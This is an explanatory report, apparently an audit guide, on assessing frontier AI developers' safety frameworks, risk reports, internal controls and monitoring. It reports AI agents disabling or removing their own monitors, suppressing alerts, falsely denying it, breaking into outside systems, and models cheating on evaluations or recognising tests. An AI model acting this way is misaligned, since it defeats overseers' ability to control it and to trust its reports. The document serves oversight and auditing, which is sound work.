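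The safeguards then have to match the threat. Filters may stop a customer from getting help with a pathogen, but a thief who has copied the model's weights can remove the filters. A framework that responded to dangerous biological abilities only with filters would be inadequate, however good the filters were. The company should also say how well a safeguard must work. None of the 12 frameworks included a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1 percent for attempts to get past them. Google DeepMind came closer for security. It used security levels published by RAND, a US research institute, and explained why a given ability called for a given level.

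Finally, the results have to be able to change the company's decisions. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the frameworks and for halting development in eight, but some of the wording was weak. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in certain circumstances. OpenAI gave its leadership responsibility for all final decisions, including accepting any remaining risk. Some discretion is probably unavoidable, since no one can write rules for every case. An assessor might accept this discretion if executives had to give the board written reasons for overriding a bad result.

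For Developer A, the findings might look like this:

| Step | What the framework provides | Assessor's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Biological weapons and cyberattacks in detail; one sentence on loss of control | Too little for Model R, which runs code on the company's own systems |
| Thresholds | Danger begins at 50 of 100 hacking tasks | Measurable, but the company gives no reason for choosing 50 |
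| Evidence | One round of tests before first use | Inadequate: Model R reached 48 in the auditor's tests and was still improving |
| Safeguards | Filters on the public app | Useful against customers, but not against a thief |
| Decisions | The chief executive "considers" the results | Inadequate: no result would block a release |

An auditor should not judge Developer A's safety framework adequate just because it does well on average, since excellent tests would be of little use if the chief executive could ignore them.

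### How published frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, carried out the most detailed grading of published frameworks. They graded the 12 that companies had published following a 2024 summit in Seoul, including Anthropic's version 2.2 from May 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0 percent, for a criterion the framework didn't mention, to 100 percent, for one it met to the highest possible standard. They published supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

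| Area | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

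The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best approach to each criterion found in the 12 frameworks. It could score three times the median using only existing practices. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy risk committees and internal auditors from banks. Even the combined framework would score only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risks, perhaps because methods for doing this don't exist yet.

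All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none expressed that tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. An IVO applying the FRONTIER Act's test to these frameworks would therefore have had to supply the probabilities itself. No company scored above 10 percent on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

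Some companies had also weakened their commitments. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for accelerating AI research relative to progress between 2020 and 2024, giving a doubling as an example, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company clearly justified its changes. Anthropic, by contrast, published extensive reasons in February 2026 when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. An assessor should read the previous version of a framework too, because a weakened promise is hard to spot in the new one alone.

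Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether a commitment was present, not whether it was adequate, so a company could score well for defining a threshold that was far too high. They also didn't examine what companies actually did, so a company that ignored its published promises would still score higher than a careful one with a vague document. The results depend on the choice of criteria too. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which assessed a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

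An assessor could still draw questions from the study. For example, if a framework scored zero for finding new risks, the assessor could ask whether anyone at the company looks for them anyway. The published quotations would save a lot of time, although the assessor would need to check them against the current version of the framework.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Nobody appears to have published a full adequacy assessment of the kind an IVO would write. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to one part of it, because in them METR judges whether the company's evidence supports its claim that a risk is low. METR rates each major claim on whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly and reasoned well from it, and states separately whether it agrees with the claim. For its Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR did its own assessment.

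#### October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company claimed that these models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It argued mainly that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic described preparing the report as practice for obligations that its own policy might later impose.

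METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. METR then interviewed one employee who hadn't seen the answers, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. Its main objection was that a model might not need to write out harmful reasoning. The model could act on something more like instinct, or recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic's monitoring and tests might then miss the problem.

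METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct its initial answer that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them instead of giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

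#### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic made a similar claim about Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, read a draft internal review, got answers to more than two dozen questions, and drew on its own tests.

METR found several steps in the argument weak. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, since the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave well in them. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs while measuring the model's abilities, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

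The other major objection concerned the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them and didn't think a survey like this would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

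Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues in a companion review of the revised version, but kept its main objections and reached the same conclusion. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original version. This is sensible because a reader who saw only the second review might not realise how much the first had changed the report.

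#### May 2026: automated research

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used the same survey to support a different claim, that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Many of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on the 16 employees' answers. This time METR saw the survey questions, details of the follow-up and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research.

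The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short, even though they all saw a substantial risk. The wording may also have influenced them, since the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

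METR found gaps in the argument as well. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without showing that it would happen first. Anthropic also considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up dramatically if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a risky field.

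METR also found that Anthropic had miscounted. One of the five employees who first gave a worrying answer never directly retracted it, so Anthropic could not properly say that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR prepared an updated review that dropped this issue and a minor one, because it expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR (2026) again recommends the original review.

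#### One verdict or two

The May review shows that an assessor can agree with a company about the overall risk and still find its case inadequate. If METR had published only a verdict of "risk very low", readers would have learned nothing about the survey. METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk in all three reviews, which might make the reviews look lenient. Anthropic could also veto publication of the March and May reviews, although METR was free to say publicly that it was conducting a review, so people might have noticed if one never appeared.

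METR's severity ratings blur this distinction. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, and it rated no issue critical in the March or May review. In May, it added that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and would have rated some issues critical if the answers hadn't reassured it. The same survey flaw could therefore have received a worse rating a few months earlier.

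An IVO should rate the evidence the company had when it made its decision. Months of uneventful public use may show that releasing Opus 4.6 was safe, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model. A model that is never released outside the company, such as Developer A's Model R, has no public use to provide such evidence.

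## How does an auditor test internal controls and risk monitoring?

Developer A's employees use Model R every day to write and run code, but the public never sees what it does. To find out whether the model is under control, an auditor has to examine the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures, automatic checks and assigned responsibilities that should prevent a failure or reveal it in time. Both compliance lists call for a "detailed assessment" of these controls, but neither explains how to test one. Accountants have rules for this, and the most useful are in *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The standard covers controls over financial reporting, so an AI auditor can borrow its methods but has to decide separately what to test.

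### Preventive and detective controls

A preventive control stops a failure before it happens. For example, Developer A's storage system might refuse to release model weights until two people have approved the request. A detective control reveals a failure that has already happened, as when a security engineer checks the access log each morning for copies that nobody approved. Most companies need both, because people find ways around preventive controls, and detecting a theft helps less if nothing slows the thief down.

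Monitoring is preventive if software checks each command before an agent runs it and blocks the dangerous ones, and detective if software reads the record afterwards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, warns that the company's monitoring is asynchronous. An agent may have completed an action before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. That matters little if the agent edited a file that someone can restore, but a great deal if it sent model weights to an outside server. An auditor should therefore expect a preventive control wherever the harm would be irreversible.

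The PCAOB tells auditors to choose controls by how well they address a risk, regardless of what the company calls them. The auditor asks what could go wrong and then selects the controls that should stop it. The auditor doesn't need to test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an aim, as it often is in AI safety. If Developer A relies on both a filter and a monitor against the same cyberattack because either one might fail, the auditor has to test both.

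### Design and operation

A control is well designed if it would work when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as written. It operates effectively if such people actually carried it out, and a control can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Suppose Developer A requires two approvals for access to model weights but lets the engineer who makes the request choose the second approver. Every request over six months has both approvals. The control operated consistently, but it was poorly designed, because an engineer with bad intentions could always ask a friend. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had the opposite problem before its huge data breach in 2017. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, recount that the company had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures but left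 known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

It makes sense to test a control's design first, since checking 60 records of a control that couldn't work wastes time. The usual method is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one case from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff. For Developer A, the auditor might follow version 2.1 of Model P from the end of its training to its release. At each step, the auditor would ask what the staff do, what would happen if the result were bad, and whether anyone has ever skipped the step.

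To test whether controls operate as designed, the auditor needs evidence of what staff did throughout the audit period. Gomez and colleagues point out that without interviews, incident records and similar material, an auditor can judge only how the controls are designed. A company could hand over all its policies and still prevent the auditor from learning whether staff follow them.

Accountants generally treat an automated control as less risky than one that depends on a person, if the company's general IT controls are sound. A program should do the same thing each time, so the auditor can test it once and then confirm that it hasn't changed. Confirming this is harder at a frontier developer, where AI agents write and change a lot of the software. The auditor may learn more from the record of changes to a safety control than from testing the control once.

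If an AI developer replaces a control during the period an audit covers, the auditor should test both the old control and the new one. Anyone who copied the model's weights under the old control still has them after it is replaced. By contrast, an accountant giving an opinion on controls as of year-end can skip the old control if the new one has run long enough to test.

### Six controls and how to test them

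The controls in the table correspond to topics and requirements in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which was filed in May, before the bill became law. The tests are ordinary audit methods applied to an AI company.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Evidence to inspect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a capability assessment | A model becomes more dangerous and nobody tests it | Records of training runs, fine-tuning and new tools; dates of assessments | List every change that met the trigger, then look for an assessment of each one |
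| Sign-off before deployment or wide internal use | People start using a model before anyone has weighed the test results | Signed decisions; the papers the approvers saw; usage logs | For every decision, compare the time of the signature with the time of first use |
| Protection of model weights | An outsider, employee or AI agent copies the weights | Access lists; approvals; storage and transfer logs | Match accesses to approvals; with the company's consent, try to obtain access without a second approval |
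| Monitoring of internal use | An agent or employee does something dangerous unnoticed | List of places where models run; monitoring logs; alerts | Compare the list with what the monitor reads; plant harmless test cases |
| Incident escalation | Staff notice a warning but nobody with the power to act hears of it | Alert records; on-call messages; incident register | Trace past incidents from the first sign to the final decision; run an unannounced drill |
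| Authority of the responsible senior officer | The officer can't stop a release that others want | Job description; board minutes; records of objections | Trace each objection to its outcome; interview the officer without other managers present |

To test the first control, the auditor should start with the training records, because checking that each of the company's assessments is complete won't reveal one that was never done. Suppose the records show five changes to Model R that met the trigger, but the safety team has only four assessments. The auditor's finding is that one change was not assessed.

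The start of wide internal use may be difficult to date. Model R might start with 20 researchers on 9 February and reach 600 employees by April, a few teams at a time, without anyone deciding to use it widely. The amendment refers to a decision to use a model "extensively internally" but gives no number. If Developer A's framework has no number either, the auditor should report this as a weakness in the design, then compare the growth in users with the date of the sign-off.

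The officer's authority is the hardest to test, because the evidence may not exist. If the officer approved all six of Developer A's decisions without objection, the models may all have been ready, or the officer may have known that objecting was pointless. The auditor can look for smaller signs of influence, such as a release that was delayed a week while someone reran a test. The auditor can also ask the officer and the chief executive, separately, what would happen if a test produced a bad result the day before a launch. If their answers differ, the officer probably has less authority than the job description suggests.

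The PCAOB says that auditors should gather more evidence about a control when it is more likely to fail or its failure would be more serious. It also says that they generally need less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is. At Developer A, one unapproved transfer of the weights might be enough to show that the approval system failed, while showing that it worked would take months of logs.

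### Judging risk monitoring

Tests before release don't find everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. Monitoring is useful when it leads to a response like this, so an auditor needs to know how much activity the monitor covers, how often it misses problems, how long alerts wait before a person reviews them, what that person then does, and who can switch the monitor off.

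#### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a model's use that is monitored, and a company can make it look higher by leaving some use out of the total. Suppose Developer A's monitor reads 98 percent of the sessions in the company's coding tool. If half of all use of Model R happens in scripts and overnight experiments that never go through the tool, the real coverage is 49 percent. The auditor should calculate the total from a source that the monitoring team doesn't control, such as records of computing time spent running Model R.

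Published figures for OpenAI show how much the total can matter. METR estimated that about 75 to 94 percent of the company's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In March, OpenAI had put the unmonitored share of its agents' activity below 0.1 percent, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. Both figures could be right if they count different kinds of activity or if OpenAI's use of agents changed in between. METR's range is also wide, with about 6 to 25 percent of traffic ineligible for monitoring, and "eligible" traffic isn't necessarily traffic that the monitor read.

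A single percentage also hides differences in what the monitor can do. In its customer guide, OpenAI distinguishes requests that it monitors and can stop automatically, requests that it monitors but doesn't stop automatically, and requests that this monitoring system doesn't cover. An auditor could use the same three categories for a company's internal agents and report what the agents in each category can do. A 6 percent gap in coverage where the agents only summarise meetings is less worrying than a 1 percent gap that includes every agent with access to the training code.

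#### Misses

OpenAI's guide also warns that monitoring can miss problems. An auditor can't estimate how often this happens from alerts alone, because a missed problem doesn't trigger one. Randomly sampling sessions that the monitor passed as harmless also helps little when real problems are rare. If one session in 10,000 contains a dangerous action, a random sample of 60 has a 0.6 percent chance of including one such session.

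A better way to test a monitor is to plant cases whose answer the auditor already knows. The auditor could have staff stage 50 harmless sessions in which an agent appears to do something forbidden, such as requesting files it doesn't need. If the monitor catches 45, the measured miss rate is 10 percent. With so few cases, the true rate for sessions of this type could be about 20 percent, so the report should give the number of cases as well as the rate.

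The rate applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the auditor thought of. A model trying to avoid the monitor may misbehave more subtly than in the staged cases, and the monitoring team may recognise the auditor's cases if they resemble last year's. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them, and this advice is even more useful here than in accounting. The auditor should also count false alarms, because a monitor that flags almost everything will miss very little but staff will soon stop paying attention to its alerts.

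#### Delay and follow-up

For each alert, the auditor should measure the delays between at least four events: the action itself, the monitor flagging it, a person looking at it and someone responding. Measuring each delay separately helps identify the remedy, since a slow monitor may need more computing power, while slow human review may require more reviewers.

The report should give the longest times that serious alerts took to reach a person and compare them with how fast the harm could happen. Average times are misleading. Suppose half of the alerts the auditor checks at Developer A reached a person within 35 minutes, but five that came in on Saturdays waited more than 40 hours. An agent can do a lot in that time, and the median of 35 minutes would conceal those delays.

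A reviewer's response to an alert may matter more than how quickly they get to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

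In this case the monitor worked and people looked into the alert, so an auditor who checked only whether someone had opened and closed it would have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have learned more by asking whether the on-call staff knew about the previous month's observations, had the authority to stop the evaluation, and had any rule for when to pass the decision to someone more senior. Warning signs are easier to recognize after a breach, and a company that stopped an evaluation at every odd signal would get little done. But the auditor can fairly expect a written reason for continuing, which a second person can then compare with the next warning.

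The developer may also have to report incidents outside the company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about its agents hijacking a wiki site. Under the Illinois amendment, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the framework promises to meet these deadlines, the auditor has to establish when someone at the company first knew enough, which could be days before a manager wrote the first memo.

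#### Who can switch it off

In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaving agents. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent suppressed alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor from a program and then told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

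Whatever the agents' reasons for doing this, the controls have a problem, because an agent that works with an employee's permissions can change whatever the employee can change, including the monitor. The auditor should list every account that is technically able to switch off monitoring, since a list of the managers authorised to do so would omit the agents. The auditor should then find out which of these accounts agents can use, and check that a person approved every change to the monitor's settings during the period.

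Even good safeguards sometimes fail, so the company also needs a way to notice when a monitor stops working. A separate system could compare the list of running agents with the list of agents sending data to the monitor, and raise an alarm when they differ. To test this system, the auditor could ask staff to switch off the monitor on a harmless agent, then time how long someone takes to notice. The agents must also be unable to tamper with the separate system, or they could switch off both it and the monitor.

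The false denial also shows that an agent's account of its own actions can be unreliable evidence. Companies increasingly use agents to write summaries and fill in records, and an auditor may receive these without knowing that an agent wrote them. An agent's statement that it left the monitor running deserves no more trust than an employee's, and the auditor should check it against a log that the agent couldn't edit.

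METR found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI says it has patched all of those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated this claim. When a company says it has fixed a problem, an auditor should either repeat the tests or state in the report that it is relying on the company's word.

Incidents like OpenAI's would also test the escalation control. Under the Illinois amendment, a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, is a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone at the company would have to decide whether an agent's false statement met that description, possibly within days and without knowing why the agent made it. The auditor can check who decided, what they knew at the time and whether they recorded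 their reasons.

### How many alerts to check

Developer A's monitor raised 1,900 alerts during the audit period, and the auditor checked a random 60. To see why that is a sensible number, suppose that staff mishandled 5 percent of all alerts. The chance that they handled any one randomly chosen alert correctly is then 0.95, and the chance that they handled all of 59 such alerts correctly is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

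or slightly less than 5 percent. If the true error rate were higher than 5 percent, a perfect sample would be even less likely. So an auditor who finds no errors in 59 alerts can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. With 58 alerts the chance would be 5.1 percent, which is just too high. The sixtieth alert gives the auditor a small margin.

If the sample contains one error, it has to be bigger. The auditor now needs the chance of finding either no errors or exactly one in a sample of *n* alerts when the true error rate is 5 percent:

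0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

This first falls below 0.05 when *n* is 93. The same calculation gives the sample sizes for other error rates:

| To be 95% confident that the error rate is below | Sample needed with no errors | Sample needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor should choose the sample size before looking at any alerts, because extending the sample after finding an error gives a bad system a second chance to pass. For example, an auditor might check 59 alerts, find one error, and pass the system if the next 34 are all correct. If the true error rate is 5 percent, the system has a 4.85 percent chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6 percent chance at the second, so the auditor's confidence is only about 92.5 percent. To keep it at 95 percent, the auditor would have to continue to 149 alerts without finding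 a second error. If the auditor instead stopped after finding one error in the original sample of 60, they could conclude only that the error rate was probably below about 7.7 percent, or about 146 of the 1,900 alerts.

Even if the sample contains no errors, 5 percent of the 1,900 alerts, or 95, could have been mishandled. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, and a few late reviews of minor alerts may not matter, but one mishandled alert about the theft of model weights could matter enormously. If 40 of the 1,900 alerts were serious, a random sample of 60 would contain only one or two of them. The auditor should read all 40 and take a random sample from the rest.

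The arithmetic also depends on how the auditor chose the alerts and what counted as an error. The auditor needs to draw the sample personally from a complete list covering the whole period. If the company's list omitted deleted alerts, or if a manager picked 60 tidy examples, the calculation would be worthless. The auditor should also decide beforehand what correct handling means. It might mean that a person looked at the alert in time, judged its seriousness reasonably, kept the evidence and passed it on if the rules said so. To test whether the seriousness was judged reasonably, the auditor has to make the judgement again from the original evidence, because a record marked "closed" doesn't show how well anyone assessed the alert.

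#### Why sampling doesn't work for three decisions

Suppose three of Developer A's six decisions were public deployments and three put a model into internal use. If one of the deployment decisions was bad, an auditor who examined two at random would miss it a third of the time. The auditor could also infer very little about the third decision from two good ones, since each involved a different model, different test results and perhaps a different deadline. Sampling would save a few days of reading but risk overlooking the most important failure of the year. The same reasoning applies to the internal decisions, so the auditor should examine all six.

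Deployment counts this small may be common. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which would be three or four a year. The auditor should also compare the company's list of deployments with records of which models customers used, to confirm that there were only three.

If all three sign-offs were sound and the evidence is reliable, the auditor knows that the control worked during the period. They can't predict much about next year from the numbers alone, because a control that fails 60 percent of the time would still work three times in a row about 6 percent of the time. For a control used this rarely, the auditor has to base any prediction mainly on its design, including whether a bad test result would automatically block a release or only prompt a discussion.

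### What internal audit adds

The company may already do some of this work through an internal audit function, a team that examines its governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that frontier developers obtained assurance on company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks, as opposed to narrow technical matters such as tests of particular models and security certificates.

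The study describes three levels at which internal auditors could work. At the model level, auditors check, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model behaves. At the system level, they check access, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they check who makes decisions and who can overrule them. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because models and attacks on them keep changing, while findings about governance last longest. But a company can have good governance on paper and broken technical controls, as Equifax did, so the study does not recommend relying on any single level.

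An internal team can also return more often than an outside auditor who comes once a year. Gomez and colleagues treat annual reviews as the baseline and suggest more frequent ones for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident. A quick review of an unexpected problem might take six to eight weeks. Software could check logging and access controls continuously. More frequent reviews can delay fixes, because the engineers who answer the auditors' questions are often the ones who should be fixing the problem.

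Internal auditors also offer a security advantage because they can examine very sensitive material without sending it outside the company. They know which teams tend to ignore a procedure, and they are still there six months later to check whether a fix has lasted. However, outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. If a developer recruits internal auditors from its safety team, they might end up checking controls they helped build, unless it imposes a waiting period.

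Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. That seems a sensible compromise, although they compared possible designs without measuring how many problems each would find.

#### When an outside auditor may rely on it

The PCAOB's standard sets a rule for when an outside auditor can use internal audit's work, which the study's main text doesn't do. The outside auditor has to assess the internal auditors' competence and objectivity, and shouldn't use their work if either is low. The riskier the control, the more of the testing the outside auditor should do personally.

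Suppose Developer A's internal auditors have already checked 400 minor alerts. They have the right skills, report to the board and had no part in building the monitor. The outside auditor could recheck a random 30 of the 400 and, if the results agreed, rely on the rest. The outside auditor should directly examine the evidence behind the decision to put Model R into internal use, because a mistake there could be very serious. If the head of internal audit reported to the executive who runs Model R, or received a bonus for releasing models on time, the outside auditor shouldn't rely on the 400 checks either.

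The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, wants a more fixed test. Its *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605* argues that the PCAOB's separate standard on internal audit leaves too much to the outside auditor's judgement. It proposes that outside auditors assess an internal audit team's competence and objectivity by whether the team follows the IIA's own standards, which include an external quality assessment at least every five years. In a letter to the PCAOB, the IIA adds that the profession has completely replaced its own rules since the board adopted its interim standards in 2003.

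The IIA has an obvious interest in making its standards the test, but an outside check of the internal team would still be useful. It would be better evidence of the team's objectivity than of its competence in this field. A team with excellent procedures could pass and still have nobody who could recognise a poor biological-weapons test. At a frontier developer, a five-year-old assessment might also predate every model the team now has to examine.

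Outside auditors should read internal audit's reports, whether or not they rely on its work. The PCAOB requires this for relevant reports issued during the year, and the reports may be an AI auditor's quickest way to learn which controls the company already knows are failing. For example, if internal audit warned in March that agents could change their own monitor's settings, and they still could in June, the outside auditor has found a problem with the company's follow-up as well as with the monitor.

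## When is a problem a "material weakness"?

If Developer A's agents can still change their own monitor's settings in June, the auditor has to tell readers how serious that is. Accountants have standard terms for grading such problems. The FRONTIER Act uses the most serious of these, "material weakness", but doesn't define it, so an IVO would have to work out what it means at an AI company.

### The three levels in financial auditing

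In AS 2201, the PCAOB applies the term to a company's controls over its financial reporting. A material weakness is one or more deficiencies that leave "a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement" of its annual or interim accounts "will not be prevented or detected on a timely basis". A misstatement is material, roughly speaking, if a reasonable investor would care about it. The standard has two lower levels as well:

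| Level | Meaning | Whom the auditor must tell in writing | Effect on the auditor's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Because of a control's design or operation, staff doing their normal work can't prevent or catch misstatements in time | Management | None |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the people who oversee financial reporting to know about | Management and the board's audit committee | None |
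| Material weakness | A material misstatement could reasonably get through | Management, the audit committee and readers of the audit report | Adverse |

A control is also deficient if the person carrying it out lacks the necessary authority or competence. At an AI company, this would include a safety chief who signs off on releases but can't refuse one.

The auditor judges severity by how likely a misstatement is to get through and how large it could be, not by whether one has already got through. Suppose a clerk who handles $400 million a year can both add new suppliers and pay them. That may be a material weakness even if every payment so far has been honest, because he could add a fake supplier and pay it. If he only buys $40,000 of stationery a year, the same fault is a minor deficiency.

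The auditor doesn't have to put a percentage on the likelihood. Under AS 2201 and the accounting rule it cites, a "reasonable possibility" is any chance that is more than remote. The auditor considers, among other things, how easily someone could steal the asset, how much judgement goes into the figure and how far one control depends on another.

Deficiencies that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness even if each is less severe on its own. For example, if a clerk is able to invent a supplier and the company checks its bank statements two months late, nobody may notice the fake supplier until the accounts are published. The auditor therefore has to consider the two problems together.

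Another control can compensate for a deficiency, but only if it is precise enough. Suppose the finance director reviews total payments each month but would notice only an excess of $20 million or more. If $5 million would be material to investors, her review doesn't compensate for the clerk's powers, because he could take $10 million without her noticing.

The PCAOB also lists four signs of a material weakness: fraud of any size by senior managers, correction of a material misstatement in published accounts, a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee. All four have close equivalents at an AI company. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic did something like correcting published accounts when it changed a published risk rating to a worse one. An auditor who finds a dangerous ability that the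 company's tests missed has good reason to suspect the whole testing process.

The auditor also asks whether the assurance these controls give would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. This test may carry over to AI better than the definition does, because it doesn't mention a misstatement's size or likelihood. A prudent official would probably not accept a monitor that the agents it monitors can switch off.

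An auditor who finds even one material weakness must issue an adverse opinion, which states that the company's controls were not effective. The company's accounts may still be correct. The auditor can't say that the controls were effective "except for" the weakness. If something restricted the auditor's work, the auditor must withhold an opinion or withdraw from the engagement.

The opinion concerns a single date, normally the end of the financial year, so a company that fixes a weakness in September can get a clean opinion for December. If it fixes the weakness the following February, it can choose to hire an auditor under the PCAOB's *AS 6115* to report on whether the weakness still exists. An IVO's report would cover a period, so it should include a weakness that ended partway through.

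### Three words without definitions

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO must report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness in achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines acceptable mitigation by weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, but none of its 22 definitions covers "failure", "deficiency" or "material weakness". Courts often assume that Congress uses a technical term in its technical sense. However, the PCAOB's definition of "material weakness" is about misstated accounts, so no one could apply it unchanged to a filter that stops a model from helping someone make biological weapons.

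It is unclear which problems the phrase covers. Suppose Developer A's safeguards are good enough overall, but one alert waited a day for review. On a narrow reading, the IVO has nothing to report, because the developer still achieved an acceptable level of mitigation. On a broader reading, the late review is a deficiency in how the developer achieves that level, so the IVO must report it. The broader reading is more sensible. On the narrow reading, all three words would apply only to a developer that had already fallen below the acceptable level, and the IVO would have no duty to report problems at a developer that barely passed.

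"Failure" has no counterpart among the accountants' levels. It could mean that a safeguard has already failed, such as when a thief gets past the access controls. It could also mean that the developer's mitigation falls below the acceptable level, whatever the cause.

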